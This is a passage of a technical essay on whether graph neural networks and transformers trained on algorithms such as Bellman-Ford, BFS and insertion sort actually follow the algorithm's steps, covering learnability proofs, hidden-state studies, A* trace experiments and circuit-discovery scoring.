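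The running example has the same problem. Depth-first search from s visits a, then b, then c, so a points to s, b to a, and c to b. Bellman-Ford ends with the same pointers. The two algorithms differ only in their intermediate steps. Bellman-Ford first points b to s and changes it to a in step 2, while depth-first search sets b's pointer only once.

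## Theory: when a network must learn the algorithm

Depth-first search and Bellman-Ford can end with identical pointers, so an accuracy score may not show which of them a network ran. A proof that every network meeting some condition must compute in a particular way might let us find out by checking the condition. Theorists have proved several results about when graph networks learn algorithms, mostly using shortest paths as the example. Most of these results concern what a network can learn to output, not its internal steps.

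### Algorithmic alignment

The theorem that The Gradient's essay credits to an MIT team, about a closer fit needing fewer examples, is the weakest of these results for this purpose. In *What Can Neural Networks Reason About?*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2019) studied why some networks learn reasoning tasks much better than others that could represent the same answers. They prove that for any graph network, there is a plain feedforward network that computes the same function, taking the whole input as one list of numbers. Yet plain networks often do badly on new inputs. In one test, networks had to predict the difference in value between the most and least valuable of 25 treasures. The plain network got 9% of test cases right. When the researchers sorted the treasures by value beforehand, it got every case right, since it only had to learn a subtraction.

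Their explanation uses sample complexity, written C(f, ε, δ). This is the smallest number of training examples from which a given training method learns the function f to within ε on at least a share 1 − δ of inputs. Suppose a network has n modules, such as the small networks M and U in each round of message passing. Functions f_1 to f_n "generate" a target function g if the network computes g once f_i replaces module i. The network aligns with g at level M if some such set of functions satisfies

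n · max over i of C(f_i, ε, δ) ≤ M

M is a number of examples, and good alignment means a small M. For Bellman-Ford, if the pooling step of a graph network takes the minimum, the message module has to learn only d_u + w_uv. A plain network has to learn the whole nested loop over steps, nodes and neighbours as a single function, which takes many more examples.

Xu and colleagues prove that a network aligned with g at level M can learn g from M examples, with an error and a failure rate that are constant multiples of ε and δ. The proof assumes that slightly different training inputs produce slightly different learned functions, and that the learned functions change at a bounded rate. It also assumes that the modules learn one after another, each with correct labels for its own output. This is close to step-level supervision without teacher forcing, because each module receives the earlier modules'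 actual outputs as input and the algorithm's correct values as targets. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that such labels are missing in practice and rely on experiments to show the same pattern in ordinary training.

One of those experiments is a shortest-path game. A player must defeat a certain monster and may fight weaker ones on the way, at a cost that depends on distance and on the difference in level. The network must predict the lowest possible total cost. Routes have up to seven stops, so Bellman-Ford needs seven iterations. Networks with seven rounds of message passing reached 95% accuracy, but networks with only four reached 94%.

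Four rounds are too few for Bellman-Ford, so Xu and colleagues propose that these networks align with a different algorithm, which works from both ends. It computes distances from the source and distances to the target at the same time, then picks the best meeting point. On the running graph with target c, two rounds give:

| Node | Distance from s, at most 2 edges | Distance to c, at most 2 edges | Sum |
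|---|---|---|---|
| s | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| a | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| b | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| c | 7 | 0 | 7 |

The smallest sum is 5, which is correct, whereas Bellman-Ford still has c at 7 after two steps. This could plausibly explain the four-round networks, but Xu and colleagues did not examine hidden states to test it. They also did not establish whether the seven-round networks run ordinary Bellman-Ford or the two-ended version with rounds left over.

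The definition of alignment permits this ambiguity because it relates a network to a function g and accepts any set of module functions that produces g. If M is small, at least one way of computing g is easy for the network to learn. There may be several such ways, and the theorem does not determine which one the network learns.

The theorem also covers only test inputs from the same distribution as the training inputs, so it does not apply to larger graphs. *Reasoning Algorithmically in Graph Neural Networks* (2024) describes a later "linear" version of the idea, based on the finding that networks with ReLU units (the function σ from the five-parameter network) tend to continue in straight lines outside their training range. A module that has to learn only d_u + w_uv can therefore stay correct on distances outside that range. If the network pools by sum, its modules have to approximate the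 minimum, which is not linear. This fits the early result that, on larger graphs, the choice of pooling mattered more than hints.

### Graph networks and dynamic programming

Bellman-Ford is an instance of dynamic programming, which solves a problem by combining the solutions to smaller ones. Xu and colleagues argued that graph networks align with dynamic programming in general. In *Graph Neural Networks are Dynamic Programmers*, Dudzik and Veličković (2022) object that this claim rested on the single example of Bellman-Ford, and that researchers had needed several specialized architectures for other algorithms.

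"Graph Neural Networks are Dynamic Programmers" describes dynamic programming and graph neural networks with one template. The template has four sets (inputs, arguments, messages and outputs), maps between them that fix where each piece of data goes, and two operations. The first operation combines the arguments of a message, and the second pools the messages that arrive at the same place. When the first is addition and the second is the minimum, the template gives exactly the Bellman-Ford formula. With vectors of real numbers and one extra learned step on the messages, it gives a standard graph network.

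The template can guide network design. Floyd-Warshall updates the distance between each pair of nodes by trying every other node as an intermediate stop, so it needs a message for every triple of nodes. A standard graph network has messages only for pairs. Dudzik and Veličković propose networks with messages for triples, the feature Triplet-GMPNN is named after.

The template is less useful for interpretability because it describes how data flows through the architecture, which training does not change. A graph network with random weights fits the template as well as one that executes the algorithm perfectly.

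### Five parameters and eight graphs

The five-parameter network from the first section performs a step of Bellman-Ford whenever w2·W11 and w2·W12 equal 1 and w2·b1 + b2 equals 0. Nerem and colleagues prove that eight tiny graphs are enough to force its parameters to meet these conditions.

Four of the graphs have a single edge, with weight a equal to 2, 4, 6 or 8. The source is at one end, and the node at the other end starts at β, the large number that stands for infinity. After one step this node should hold a. The network gives it

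σ( w2 · min( σ(W11·β + b1), σ(W12·a + b1) ) + b2 )

If the minimum falls on the term with β, the output does not depend on a, so it can be right for at most one of the four graphs. If the inner σ cuts the other term to zero, the output is again a constant and can be right for at most one graph. At least two graphs are left, and for those

w2·W12·a + (w2·b1 + b2) = a

Two different values of a determine a straight line, so its slope w2·W12 must be 1 and its intercept w2·b1 + b2 must be 0.

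The remaining four graphs have two edges, with weights a and 0, and start from the state in the trace after step 1. The middle node already has the value a, and the far node must be updated to the same value. The same reasoning gives w2·W11 = 1. A network that gets all eight graphs right therefore performs a correct Bellman-Ford step on every graph whose weights add up to less than β.

The result holds approximately when the network makes small errors on the eight graphs. If every output on those graphs is within ε/20 of its target, then on any graph a node whose correct value is x gets a value between (1 − ε)x − ε and (1 + ε)x + ε. For example, ε = 0.1 corresponds to errors of up to 0.005 on the eight graphs. Starting from the correct row 2 on the running graph, the network would then give c a value between 4.4 and 5.6 after step 3, where the correct value is 5.

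A network this small has little room to do anything else, and its labels are the results of single steps. Neither condition holds in the setting of the main theorem.

### Forcing K steps from the final distances

The main theorem concerns networks of any width with L layers, each of which pools by minimum. The message and update functions in each layer are themselves small networks with m layers of weights. The training loss is

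loss = average error on the training graphs + η · (number of non-zero parameters)

The training set must include specific graphs, most of which are chains of K + 1 edges. In these chains, the first edge has a weight between 0 and 2K, one later edge has weight 0 or 2K + 1, and all others have weight 0. The remaining graphs are two very short chains and one ladder-shaped graph. Each node's only label is its distance after K steps. Training uses no hints, so a network trained on two steps of Bellman-Ford never receives a target for the distances after the first step.

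The theorem requires at least as many layers as steps (L ≥ K). Let M now be the number of nodes that count towards the error. Suppose η is below 1 / (2M(mL + mK + K)) and the loss is within ε of its minimum, for some ε smaller than η. Then on every graph, the network's output for a node with K-step distance x lies between (1 − Mε)x and (1 + Mε)x. For a network with m = L = K = 2, these conditions keep Mε below 5%, so on the running graph the output for c after two steps would be within 0.35 of 7.

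The number mL + mK + K is the smallest number of non-zero parameters with which such a network can do the task. Nerem and colleagues reach it by counting what each part of the network needs:

1. In every layer, the update function must not be constant. If it were, the two nodes of a one-edge graph would get the same value and could never differ again, although their distances are 0 and 1. An update function with m layers of weights needs at least one non-zero weight in each, which gives mL over the whole network.
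2. In at least K layers, the message function must depend on both the neighbour's value and the edge weight. Its m layers of weights need at least one non-zero weight each, which gives mK.
3. In those K layers, the first set of weights needs a second non-zero entry, one for the neighbour's value and one for the edge weight. This adds K.

For m = L = K = 2 the total is 4 + 4 + 2 = 10.

The ladder graph makes K such layers necessary. It has two parallel rows of nodes, v_0 to v_K and u_0 to u_K, with v_0 as the source. Edges within a row have weight 0, and diagonal edges from each node to the next position in the other row have weight 1. After K steps the distance is 0 at v_K and 1 at u_K. But v_K and u_K have the same neighbours, and each has one edge of weight 0 and one of weight 1. Only a layer that uses both the edge weights and the neighbours' values can distinguish them and carry the difference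 between the rows one position further.

Bellman-Ford itself achieves zero error with exactly mL + mK + K non-zero parameters. An extra parameter costs η, which is more than the allowed gap ε. With fewer parameters, some pair of nodes gets equal values when their distances differ by 1, and that error costs more than the whole penalty. A network near the minimum must therefore have exactly this number of parameters, in this arrangement, and all its biases must be zero. Whatever its original width, it reduces to

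h_v after step k = μ_k · min over neighbours u of ( h_u after step k−1 + ν_k · w_uv )

with two numbers, μ_k and ν_k, per step. The chains in the training set then fix certain products of these numbers.

They do not fix each number separately, because the labels cover only the last step. For K = 2 and zero error, μ_1 can be any positive number as long as ν_1 is 1, μ_2 is 1/μ_1 and ν_2 is μ_1. If μ_1 is 3, the network works like this on the running graph:

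| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bellman-Ford after step 1 | 2 | 5 | ∞ |
| Network after layer 1 | 6 | 15 | 3β |
| Bellman-Ford after step 2 | 2 | 3 | 7 |
| Network after layer 2 | 2 | 3 | 7 |

At node b in layer 2, the network compares 15 with 6 + 3·1 = 9 and divides the smaller number by 3. The hidden values are the algorithm's row multiplied by a single factor, which is the same for all nodes and graphs. The proof also does not determine which entry of the hidden vector carries the value or, if the network has more layers than steps, which layers pass messages. With four layers and K = 2, any two can pass messages while the other two copy.

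These freedoms are mild, since an alignment map can recover the trace by finding the right entry and dividing by a constant. This makes the result a much stronger answer key than a record of what the network was trained on. Remarkably, the network learns the steps with only the final distances as training targets. The sparsity penalty constrains the steps, which one might have expected to require hints.

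### Networks trained with and without the penalty

The number of non-zero parameters is not differentiable, so gradient descent cannot minimise this loss directly. Nerem and colleagues instead penalised the sum of the parameters' absolute values (an L1 penalty). They trained a two-layer network with 64 hidden units on two steps of Bellman-Ford, adding eight more chains to the required graphs because this made training easier. They then trained the same network without a penalty.

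On 200 test graphs, including complete graphs with up to 200 nodes, the test loss, which measures relative error, was 0.006 with the penalty and 0.288 without it. The table gives the relative error of both networks on sparse random graphs for two steps and for six steps, which required applying the network three times in a row.

| Nodes | 2 steps, no penalty | 2 steps, L1 penalty | 6 steps, no penalty | 6 steps, L1 penalty |
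|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.02% | 0.36% | 6.17% | 0.22% |
| 500 | 2.42% | 0.36% | 8.81% | 0.29% |
| 1,000 | 1.83% | 0.35% | 9.51% | 0.41% |

The network without a penalty has an error of about 2% at every size after two steps, so it could easily seem to have learned the algorithm. With repeated use, its error grows three- to fivefold over six steps, while the penalised network's error stays below half a percent.

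The parameters of the penalised network settled close to the sparse solution, up to a rescaling that the proof allows, in which the first layer multiplies everything by some factor and the second layer divides it out. Nerem and colleagues also report that the network's final loss meets the theorem's condition, so the theorem applies to a network produced by ordinary training and not only to an ideal minimum.

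This guarantee does not extend to executors in general. The networks behind the CLRS scores are trained on random graphs without this kind of penalty, and they output pointers. Even for shortest paths, the guarantee holds only for a network trained to meet its conditions.

### The 2026 learnability results

Wittig, Vasileiou and colleagues (2026), in *Which Algorithms Can Graph Neural Networks Learn?*, ask how far such guarantees extend beyond Bellman-Ford. Their general theorem has two main requirements. First, there must be a distance between inputs under which every network in the class changes its output at a bounded rate. Second, for any radius r, there must be a finite set of inputs such that every possible input, including arbitrarily large graphs, is within r of one of them.

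Given these, the proof is short. Take such a finite set as the training set, and let x_i be the training input nearest to some new input x. For the network f and the target f*,

|f(x) − f*(x)| ≤ |f(x) − f(x_i)| + |f(x_i) − f*(x_i)| + |f*(x_i) − f*(x)|

The middle term is the training error. The outer terms are small because x is close to x_i and both functions change slowly. For example, if neither function changes faster than 2 units per unit of distance, r is 0.1, and the error at x_i is 0.05, then the error at x is at most 0.2 + 0.05 + 0.2 = 0.45. A smaller r tightens the bound. The bound requires a limit on the network's rate of change, which a penalty in the loss enforces. The theorem also assumes that networks within that limit can come arbitrarily close to the target.

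Wittig and colleagues prove that graph networks meet the two requirements if they pool by minimum, maximum, mean or a suitably normalised sum. The theorem then covers K steps of Bellman-Ford and dynamic programs such as the knapsack problem (choosing the most valuable items that fit a weight limit) when the number of items is bounded. It also covers PageRank, which scores nodes by how well connected they are. PageRank's truncation error after K rounds is at most ξ^K, where ξ is the damping factor. With ξ = 0.85, 29 rounds are enough to get within 0.01 on a graph of any size.

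This class is wide, but the theorem establishes less about each network than the Bellman-Ford result does. Wittig and colleagues define an algorithm as a map from graphs to numbers, so two procedures with the same output are the same algorithm. "Learning Bellman-Ford" therefore means outputting the right distances on every graph. That is a far stronger property than a high score on 64-node graphs, but an interpretability researcher would still not know what the hidden layers do.

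The theorem also guarantees that a suitable training set exists, but gives no practical way to build it. Bellman-Ford is again the exception. For K steps, Wittig and colleagues construct a training set of K + 1 chains and replace the count of non-zero parameters with a differentiable penalty that weights each layer differently. If the loss is within ε of its minimum, for ε below one half, the network's output for every K-step distance x is within ε(x + 1) of x. With K = 2 and ε = 0.1, training on three chains to that loss puts the output for c within 0.8 of its true distance, 7.

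The trade-off is a more restricted network, with exactly K layers and a pooling step that handles a single number. The penalty's strength and the edge weights in the chains also grow exponentially with K, though Wittig and colleagues outline ways around this.

In their shortest-path experiments, the new penalty gave a test error of 0.0032 or 0.0033 at every size from 64 to 1,024 nodes. An ordinary L1 penalty gave between 0.0053 and 0.0061. A penalty on squared weights gave between 0.013 and 0.037, with large differences between runs.

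They also prove that a standard graph network cannot approximate shortest-path distances unless the input marks the source. In a triangle with equal weights, for instance, the network cannot distinguish the three nodes, so it has to give them the same value, although the source's distance is 0 and the others' distances are not. On random graphs with 64 nodes, the test error was 0.97 without a mark and 0.0035 with one. They prove that even with one marked node, such a network cannot approximate the total weight of a minimum spanning tree, which requires a more expressive type of network.

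Other tasks are possible but fall outside the theorem. A network that pools by summing can count a node's neighbours exactly. But neighbour counts have no upper limit, so no finite set of graphs comes close to all of them, and the general theorem does not apply. Wittig and colleagues say only that such functions may not be learnable, because their conditions are sufficient but may not be necessary.

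### Does training favour parallel algorithms?

All the guarantees above assume that the network's loss is already low. Wittig and colleagues state that they do not prove that gradient descent achieves this. The most explicit account so far of which solutions training tends to find is an unproven hypothesis.

Saldyt and Kambhampati propose that gradient descent is best at learning algorithms in the complexity class NC. This class contains the problems that a computer with many processors can solve in a number of steps that grows only as a power of the logarithm of the input size. Most computer scientists believe that some efficiently solvable problems are not in NC, which would make them inherently sequential. BFS is in NC, but depth-first search is probably not.

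Their main evidence is the large gap in accuracy between BFS and depth-first search, which remained when they lengthened the BFS traces and simplified the depth-first ones. They also cite an earlier result on transformers trained to decide whether a list contains an odd number of ones. A sequential procedure solves this at any length, but the trained networks behaved as if they added up the ones and then tested whether the total was odd. This parallel method did not generalise perfectly. The insertion-sort network settled nearly all its pointers in the first few rounds, which also suggests a parallel method.

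Saldyt and Kambhampati call the hypothesis preliminary, and the direct evidence covers only three algorithms, on graph attention networks, with data from one benchmark. These networks update every node in every round, so to run a sequential algorithm they must learn to leave almost everything unchanged. The preference for parallel algorithms may therefore come from the architecture more than from gradient descent. Depth-first search is also learnable with a different setup, since networks scored perfectly on it with reversed pointers.

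A further difficulty is that NC classifies problems, and one problem can have many algorithms. Parallel BFS takes 999 rounds to get from one end of a chain of 1,000 nodes to the other, which is not fast in the sense that NC requires. The problem is in NC because a different algorithm repeatedly squares a matrix of connections, doubling the distance covered each time, so ten squarings are enough. Knowing that the problem is in NC might therefore help predict that a network will learn to answer reachability questions, but not that it will do so one layer of nodes at a time.

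Saldyt and Kambhampati allow for other causes. One is that exact algorithms need hidden states in which single numbers have precise meanings, and such sparse solutions are hard to find in training among the many dense ones that work nearly as well. The shortest-path experiments offer some support for this. Training without a sparsity penalty found a solution with an error of about 2%, and the network learned Bellman-Ford only when the penalty was added.

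## Whether networks trained on the steps follow the steps

Nerem and colleagues can prove what their sparse shortest-path network computes. For other executors, researchers have to inspect the trained network to see whether it follows the steps it was trained on. The few studies that do this mostly cover Bellman-Ford and insertion sort. They usually find that the network partially matches the reference algorithm, either for the first few steps of a run or for inputs close to the training data. For insertion sort, they find almost no match.

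Saldyt and Kambhampati call a network effective if it gives the right answers, but they expect more of a faithful one. It should be perfectly accurate on graphs of every size, its hidden states should contain whatever the algorithm keeps track of, and it should have recognisable mechanisms for the algorithm's operations. They used the network's hint predictions to assess its hidden states and its attention weights to assess its mechanisms.

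### Hint predictions during a run

Saldyt and Kambhampati trained graph attention networks with 128 numbers per node on the CLRS traces, then compared the hints decoded at each step with the reference trace. For Bellman-Ford, the predictions were good only early in the run. The BFS networks also soon diverged from the trace, although their final answers were nearly perfect. On the running graph, such a network might give the correct distances (2, 5, ∞) after step 1 and wrong ones after step 2, yet still end with the right predecessors.

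A network that gives correct answers but predicts the hints (the algorithm's intermediate steps) poorly may be following a different procedure, or its decoder may be at fault. Saldyt and Kambhampati point out that a BFS network with nearly perfect answers has probably learned to track which nodes it has reached, so the decoder may be failing to turn the hidden state back into hints. Huang and colleagues note that the loss trains the encoder, processor and decoder together, so poor performance can't be traced to one part from the loss alone.

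Errors can also build up when a network runs on its own predictions. *Closed-Loop Graph Algorithm Execution with Small Language Models* measures this in a different setting, where a language model picks one action at a time and an ordinary program keeps the state. On Dijkstra's algorithm, one fine-tuned model picked the correct action in 83.5% of reference states but got only 13.3% of complete runs right. In the failed runs, its first mistake came after an average of three or four correct actions, out of about 25. On BFS, the same model got 99.9% of actions and 97.3% of runs right.

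A tester could distinguish errors carried over from earlier steps from a wrong procedure by giving the network the correct state at every step and checking only its next prediction.

### Attention and edge weights

In a graph attention network that runs Bellman-Ford, the attention weights should reflect the algorithm's choices. On the running graph, each node should put all its weight on the node listed here:

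| Step | Node a | Node b | Node c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | s | s | c itself, as the search has reached none of its neighbours |
| 2 | s | a | b |
| 3 | s | a | b |

Saldyt and Kambhampati set the weights of networks to run the algorithm exactly and obtained attention patterns like this one. The learned attention for BFS and Bellman-Ford barely resembled these patterns early in the run and deviated from them afterwards.

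This comparison may be too strict because more than one attention pattern can implement the same algorithm. In step 2, node a could attend to itself instead of s and still keep its distance of 2. A mismatch at node b in the same step would be more serious because only the offer from a gives the correct value of 3.

It is also unclear where these networks add up distances. In the standard graph attention network, an edge's weight affects how much attention a node pays to a neighbour, but isn't included in the vector the node receives. If node b attends fully to a, it receives a's vector, which may hold the distance 2, but not the weight 1 of the edge between them. The decoder has access to edge weights, and Saldyt and Kambhampati remark that "a surprising amount of computation" happens there. They suggest that trained networks either pass edge weights through the attention weights or leave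 the addition to the decoder.

This matters when such a network is used as ground truth. If the decoder does the addition, the value d_b = 3 may never appear in the processor's output, and an alignment map that looks for it there would fail even if the network as a whole runs Bellman-Ford.

Saldyt and Kambhampati also tried a modified network that adds edge information directly to the hidden states. This raised mean accuracy on Bellman-Ford from 86.6% to 90.7% and made accuracy vary much less between runs, but the best runs of the two networks were almost equally accurate (92.2% and 92.7%). Large networks can apparently do well without this change. In tiny networks with four numbers per node, which have little room for workarounds, architectural changes raised mean accuracy from 39.0% to 74.4%.

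Saldyt and Kambhampati found no strong relation between their networks' accuracy and faithfulness, whether they measured faithfulness by hint predictions or by attention. Picking the most accurate network is therefore not a reliable way to get a faithful one.

### Early answers in insertion sort

Many researchers regard hints as a safeguard against a network learning a different algorithm from the intended one. *Triplet Edge Attention for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2023) gives the example of a network trained on insertion sort, which might learn heapsort or quicksort without hints.

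In *From Shortcut Learning to Discrete Neural Insertion Sort*, Mylonas and Spyropoulos tested whether training a network on an algorithm's intermediate steps, called hints, makes it follow those steps. They trained the official CLRS baseline on insertion sort with hints and recorded the losses on the final answer and the hints separately. Over 1,000 training steps, the answer loss fell quickly while the hint loss barely moved. On lists of 16 numbers, the accuracy of one representative hint stayed low throughout.

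They then applied the final-answer decoder to the hidden state after every step for 64 lists. The decoded answer was fully sorted for 5 lists at step 2, 13 at step 3, 32 at step 4 and 52 by step 10. Insertion sort itself finished 5 of the lists at step 14 and the other 59 at step 15.

After three steps, insertion sort has sorted only the first four numbers and has not processed the other twelve. If the full order can be decoded from the hidden state at that point, the state must reflect comparisons that the algorithm has not made yet. A random ordering of 16 numbers is correct only about once in 21 trillion tries, so luck is not a plausible explanation.

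Mylonas and Spyropoulos note that they used the decoder at steps where the network does not normally use it, and that an early sorted answer does not show which procedure produced it. Saldyt and Kambhampati trained for only 10,000 steps, and the hint loss might have fallen with more training. Hints may also influence the network without preventing it from reaching the answer before the algorithm does. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova's insertion-sort network, for example, partly kept the algorithm's order.

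Sorting offers an unusually easy shortcut. The baseline sends messages between all pairs of numbers, so a single round could compute how many others are smaller than each number, which determines its place in the sorted list. Graph search is harder to shortcut if messages travel only along the graph's edges. But most CLRS processors connect all pairs of nodes on graph tasks too, and they train on the same kind of hints and loss. The insertion-sort result shows that this training doesn't force a network to follow the algorithm's steps when a shorter route to the answer exists.

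### The hidden states of Bellman-Ford networks

Mirjanić, Pascanu and Veličković (2023), in *Latent Space Representations of Neural Algorithmic Reasoners*, studied the hidden states of a Bellman-Ford executor. They used a simplified pointer graph network that represents each node as a vector of 128 numbers. Its only non-linear operation is taking the maximum over messages, and it can express Bellman-Ford exactly. They recorded every node's vector after each step, then combined each graph's vectors at that step into one by taking the largest value in each position. They then looked for the directions in which these combined vectors vary most.

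Three directions accounted for 96.4% of the variation, compared with 2.3% if it were spread evenly over all 128. The vectors changed much more between the steps of a run than between graphs, so they mainly reflect how far the run has progressed. Most procedures that work in rounds would produce this pattern, not just Bellman-Ford. Combining the nodes' vectors also hides which distance belongs to which node.

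Mirjanić and colleagues next compared graphs on which Bellman-Ford makes identical choices. To create them, give each node v any number h(v) and change the weight of the edge from u to v to

w(u,v) + h(u) − h(v)

The length of every route from s to v then changes by the same amount, h(s) − h(v), so the routes keep their ranking. On the running graph, setting h to 1 at a and 0 elsewhere lowers the weight of the edge from s to a to 1 and raises the weight of the edge from a to b to 2. Bellman-Ford's rows become (1, 5, ∞), (1, 3, 7) and (1, 3, 5). Only a's distance differs from the original, and the predecessors are unchanged at every step.

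The network's hidden states for eight families of graphs formed eight clearly separate clusters. Graphs in the same family share an execution of the algorithm, so a network that follows the steps should show this pattern. However, they also share all their edges and have similar weights, so the clusters might reflect the similar inputs rather than the shared execution.

A stronger test changed the hidden states during the run. Within each family of graphs, the states varied mainly along one direction. Removing the component along that direction cut accuracy from 93.6% to 63.5%. Adding noise along it reduced accuracy to 88.6%, while noise in a random direction had almost no effect (93.2%). The network's answers therefore depend on this direction, which probably carries information about distances, since the graphs in a family differ in their distances but not in their predecessors. The experiment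 did not test this interpretation.

The network's answers were also closer to Bellman-Ford's than to those of three faulty variants, which compare single edge weights instead of whole distances, shrink distances by a constant factor, or add noise to them. The first variant matched the network worst, so the network probably did not learn that simpler rule.

However, nearly every node that ended with a wrong predecessor had the right one at an earlier step. Bellman-Ford would not make this mistake, because once it has found a node's shortest distance, no later route can be shorter. In one example with ten nodes, a network had the correct predecessor for every node it had reached by step 4, then changed three of them to wrong ones in the last step. In each case it was choosing between two routes of similar length, such as 1.69 and 1.60.

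The network also failed on long distances. Doubling all of a graph's weights doubles the distances but leaves Bellman-Ford's choices unchanged. The network, however, made more errors as distances grew, and it was wrong about every node whose predicted distance was above 1.5. On graphs with fewer edges, where routes are longer, its accuracy dropped from 93% to 87%, and scaling the weights down restored it. Triplet-GMPNN, a more powerful executor, handled long distances well, so not all hint-trained networks have this weakness.

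Stopping the run early reduced accuracy sharply, the opposite of what the insertion-sort result might suggest. Mirjanić and colleagues take this as evidence that the network handles each new node at the same step as Bellman-Ford. But if messages travel only along edges, information from the source needs those steps to reach distant nodes, whatever procedure the network follows. Running the network for too long also reduced accuracy, though less, whereas extra steps of Bellman-Ford change nothing.

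### What the hidden vector carries between steps

In CLRS, the input and the hints at one step contain everything needed to work out the next step, so the algorithm does not need the hidden vector that the standard executor also passes on. Bohde, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *On the Markov Property of Neural Algorithmic Reasoning*, trained networks that pass only the decoded hints from one step to the next. They also tried a gated version that lets some of the hidden vector through, with a penalty in the loss for doing so. The table gives scores on inputs of 64 nodes, averaged over ten runs.

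| Algorithm | Hints and hidden vector | Hints only | Hints and gated hidden vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| BFS | 99.5% | 99.3% | 100.0% |
| Bellman-Ford | 97.7% | 98.5% | 99.2% |
| Depth-first search | 30.3% | 97.1% | 74.3% |
| Insertion sort | 70.6% | 95.2% | 98.4% |
| Floyd-Warshall | 53.0% | 38.1% | 56.3% |

Removing the hidden vector improved results on 23 of the 30 algorithms, most of all on depth-first search. It made results worse on tasks such as Floyd-Warshall, and this seems to have happened because the network became harder to train. Early in training the decoded hints are often wrong, and a network with no other memory has to compute each step from those wrong hints.

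The gated version scored higher than the standard network on all 30 algorithms. On Floyd-Warshall, the amount of hidden information passing through the gate fell nearly to zero during training, while the standard network's hidden vector stayed large.

The simplest explanation is that standard executors store something in the hidden vector that works on small inputs but fails on larger ones. But Bohde and colleagues compared separately trained networks, so their results do not show what any particular network stored.

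A network that passes only its decoded hints from one step to the next makes a better test case for interpretability, because those hints are all it retains from earlier steps. But the hints can be soft values, such as a probability for each possible predecessor, which can carry more information than a single pointer. Some later executors avoid this by restricting the states passed between steps to discrete values.

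### Transformers that write out their search

Transformers can write an algorithm's trace as text before they answer, so a program can check every step. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained transformers with about 380 million parameters from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. Each training example contained a maze, the trace of an A* search and the resulting path. At each step, A*, a relative of Dijkstra's algorithm, explores the cell with the lowest sum of known distance from the start and estimated distance to the goal.

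The checking program replayed each trace the network wrote. It rejected a trace if any step was illegal, such as entering a wall, or if the final path didn't match the search. One network found a correct path for 79.9% of mazes like those it was trained on, and 97.7% of these correct answers had a valid trace. For a network trained instead on mazes with loops, the figures were 56.2% and 81.1%.

Valmeekam and colleagues trained a network on traces of 1,000 to 3,500 tokens and tested it on mazes that need shorter or longer traces. The match weakened on harder mazes.

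| Length of the correct trace | Correct paths | Valid traces among correct paths |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1,000 tokens | 72.8% | 93.2% |
| 1,000–3,500 (as in training) | 67.8% | 87.9% |
| 3,500–4,000 | 35.0% | 61.7% |
| 4,000–4,500 | 16.2% | 51.8% |

A single mistake invalidates a trace, so longer traces should fail more often. But if the network made errors at a constant rate per token, about 80% of the traces in the last two rows would be valid. The actual figures are lower, which suggests that the network follows A* less closely outside its training range.

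Valmeekam and colleagues then shuffled the training traces, so that each maze came with the trace of an unrelated maze. On familiar mazes, a network trained on these data found 83.3% of paths, compared with 79.9% for the network trained on correct traces and 10.0% for one trained without traces. With the other kind of training maze, shuffled traces gave 89.1% and correct traces 56.2%. The networks trained on shuffled traces never wrote a trace that was valid for the maze they were given.

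It is unclear why irrelevant traces help so much. Consistency may play a part, since accuracy fell when only some of the traces were shuffled and recovered as the shuffled share approached 100%. Training on steps from the wrong problem improved the answers as much as training on the right steps, so a large improvement does not show that the network follows the algorithm's steps. This undermines a natural argument for treating trained executors as ground truth.

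Further training on answers alone can also weaken the link between correct answers and valid traces. Valmeekam and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward correct paths, regardless of the trace. For the network trained on mazes with loops, the rate of correct paths on such mazes rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of those correct paths with valid traces fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. The other network's traces on familiar mazes stayed valid.

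These experiments show that a network can learn to write an algorithm's steps without depending on them for its answer. They concern written traces, so they don't show how the hidden states produce the path.

### What the training label is worth

A network trained on Bellman-Ford was meant to learn that algorithm, so a reasonable first hypothesis is that it computes the algorithm's steps. Decoding the hints at every step is an easy way to test this. If the decoded hints match the algorithm's trace on larger graphs and at distances absent from training, the hypothesis becomes more credible, although the network may still compute the answer another way. A mismatch may come from the decoder rather than the network.

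The label can also be right for some inputs and wrong for others. Mirjanić and colleagues' network approximates Bellman-Ford fairly well when distances are short and the competing routes differ clearly in length. An interpretability method that found a departure from the algorithm at long distances would be correct, but a test graded by the label would mark it wrong. The same kind of test would mark a method correct if it output "insertion sort" for the CLRS baseline, even though half the test lists were already in order after four steps.

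## Circuits found in networks that compute shortest paths

The sparse shortest-path network of Nerem and colleagues is backed by a proof, which makes it a better standard than training labels for testing an interpretability method. Jesse He and colleagues used it to test circuit discovery, the search for a small subnetwork, or circuit, that accounts for a behaviour. They say their method, MINAR, is the first to automate this search in graph networks.

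Most earlier work on circuits concerns language models, where nobody knows the correct circuit. In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) tested their method against circuits that other researchers had found by hand, which they acknowledge are imperfect.

### Scoring the connections

Circuit discovery treats the network as a graph whose nodes are neurons. Below, a "connection" joins two neurons, and an "edge" joins two nodes of the input graph.

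Activation patching measures a connection's importance directly. It is in effect an interchange intervention on a single connection, with a clean input as the base and a corrupted input that lacks the relevant information as the source. The connection's effect is the resulting change in the output. Each connection needs a separate run, and the smallest network that He and colleagues study has 18,240 connections.

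Edge attribution patching, which Syed and colleagues introduced, estimates all the effects from two forward runs and one backward run:

score(i → j) = (z'_i − z_i) · ∂L/∂(neuron j)

Here z_i is neuron i's value on the clean input and z'_i is its value on the corrupted one. L measures how far apart the network's outputs on the two inputs are, and the derivative measures how sensitive L is to a small change at neuron j. The score is a first-order estimate, so it assumes that this sensitivity stays the same however large the change.

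For shortest paths, the clean input assigns 0 to the source and 1,000, which stands for infinity, to every other node. The corrupted input swaps these values and sets every edge weight to 0. On the running graph, a correct two-step network outputs (0, 2, 3, 7) for s, a, b and c on the clean input, and 0 for every node on the corrupted one. Both inputs have the same nodes and edges, so each node's two values can be compared.

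The first-order estimate can miss important connections, for example when a network pools by minimum. In step 2, node b receives an offer of 5 from s and one of 3 from a. If the corruption lowers the offer from s to 0, the minimum drops from 3 to 0. But a small change to the 5 does not affect the minimum, so the derivative and the score are both 0.

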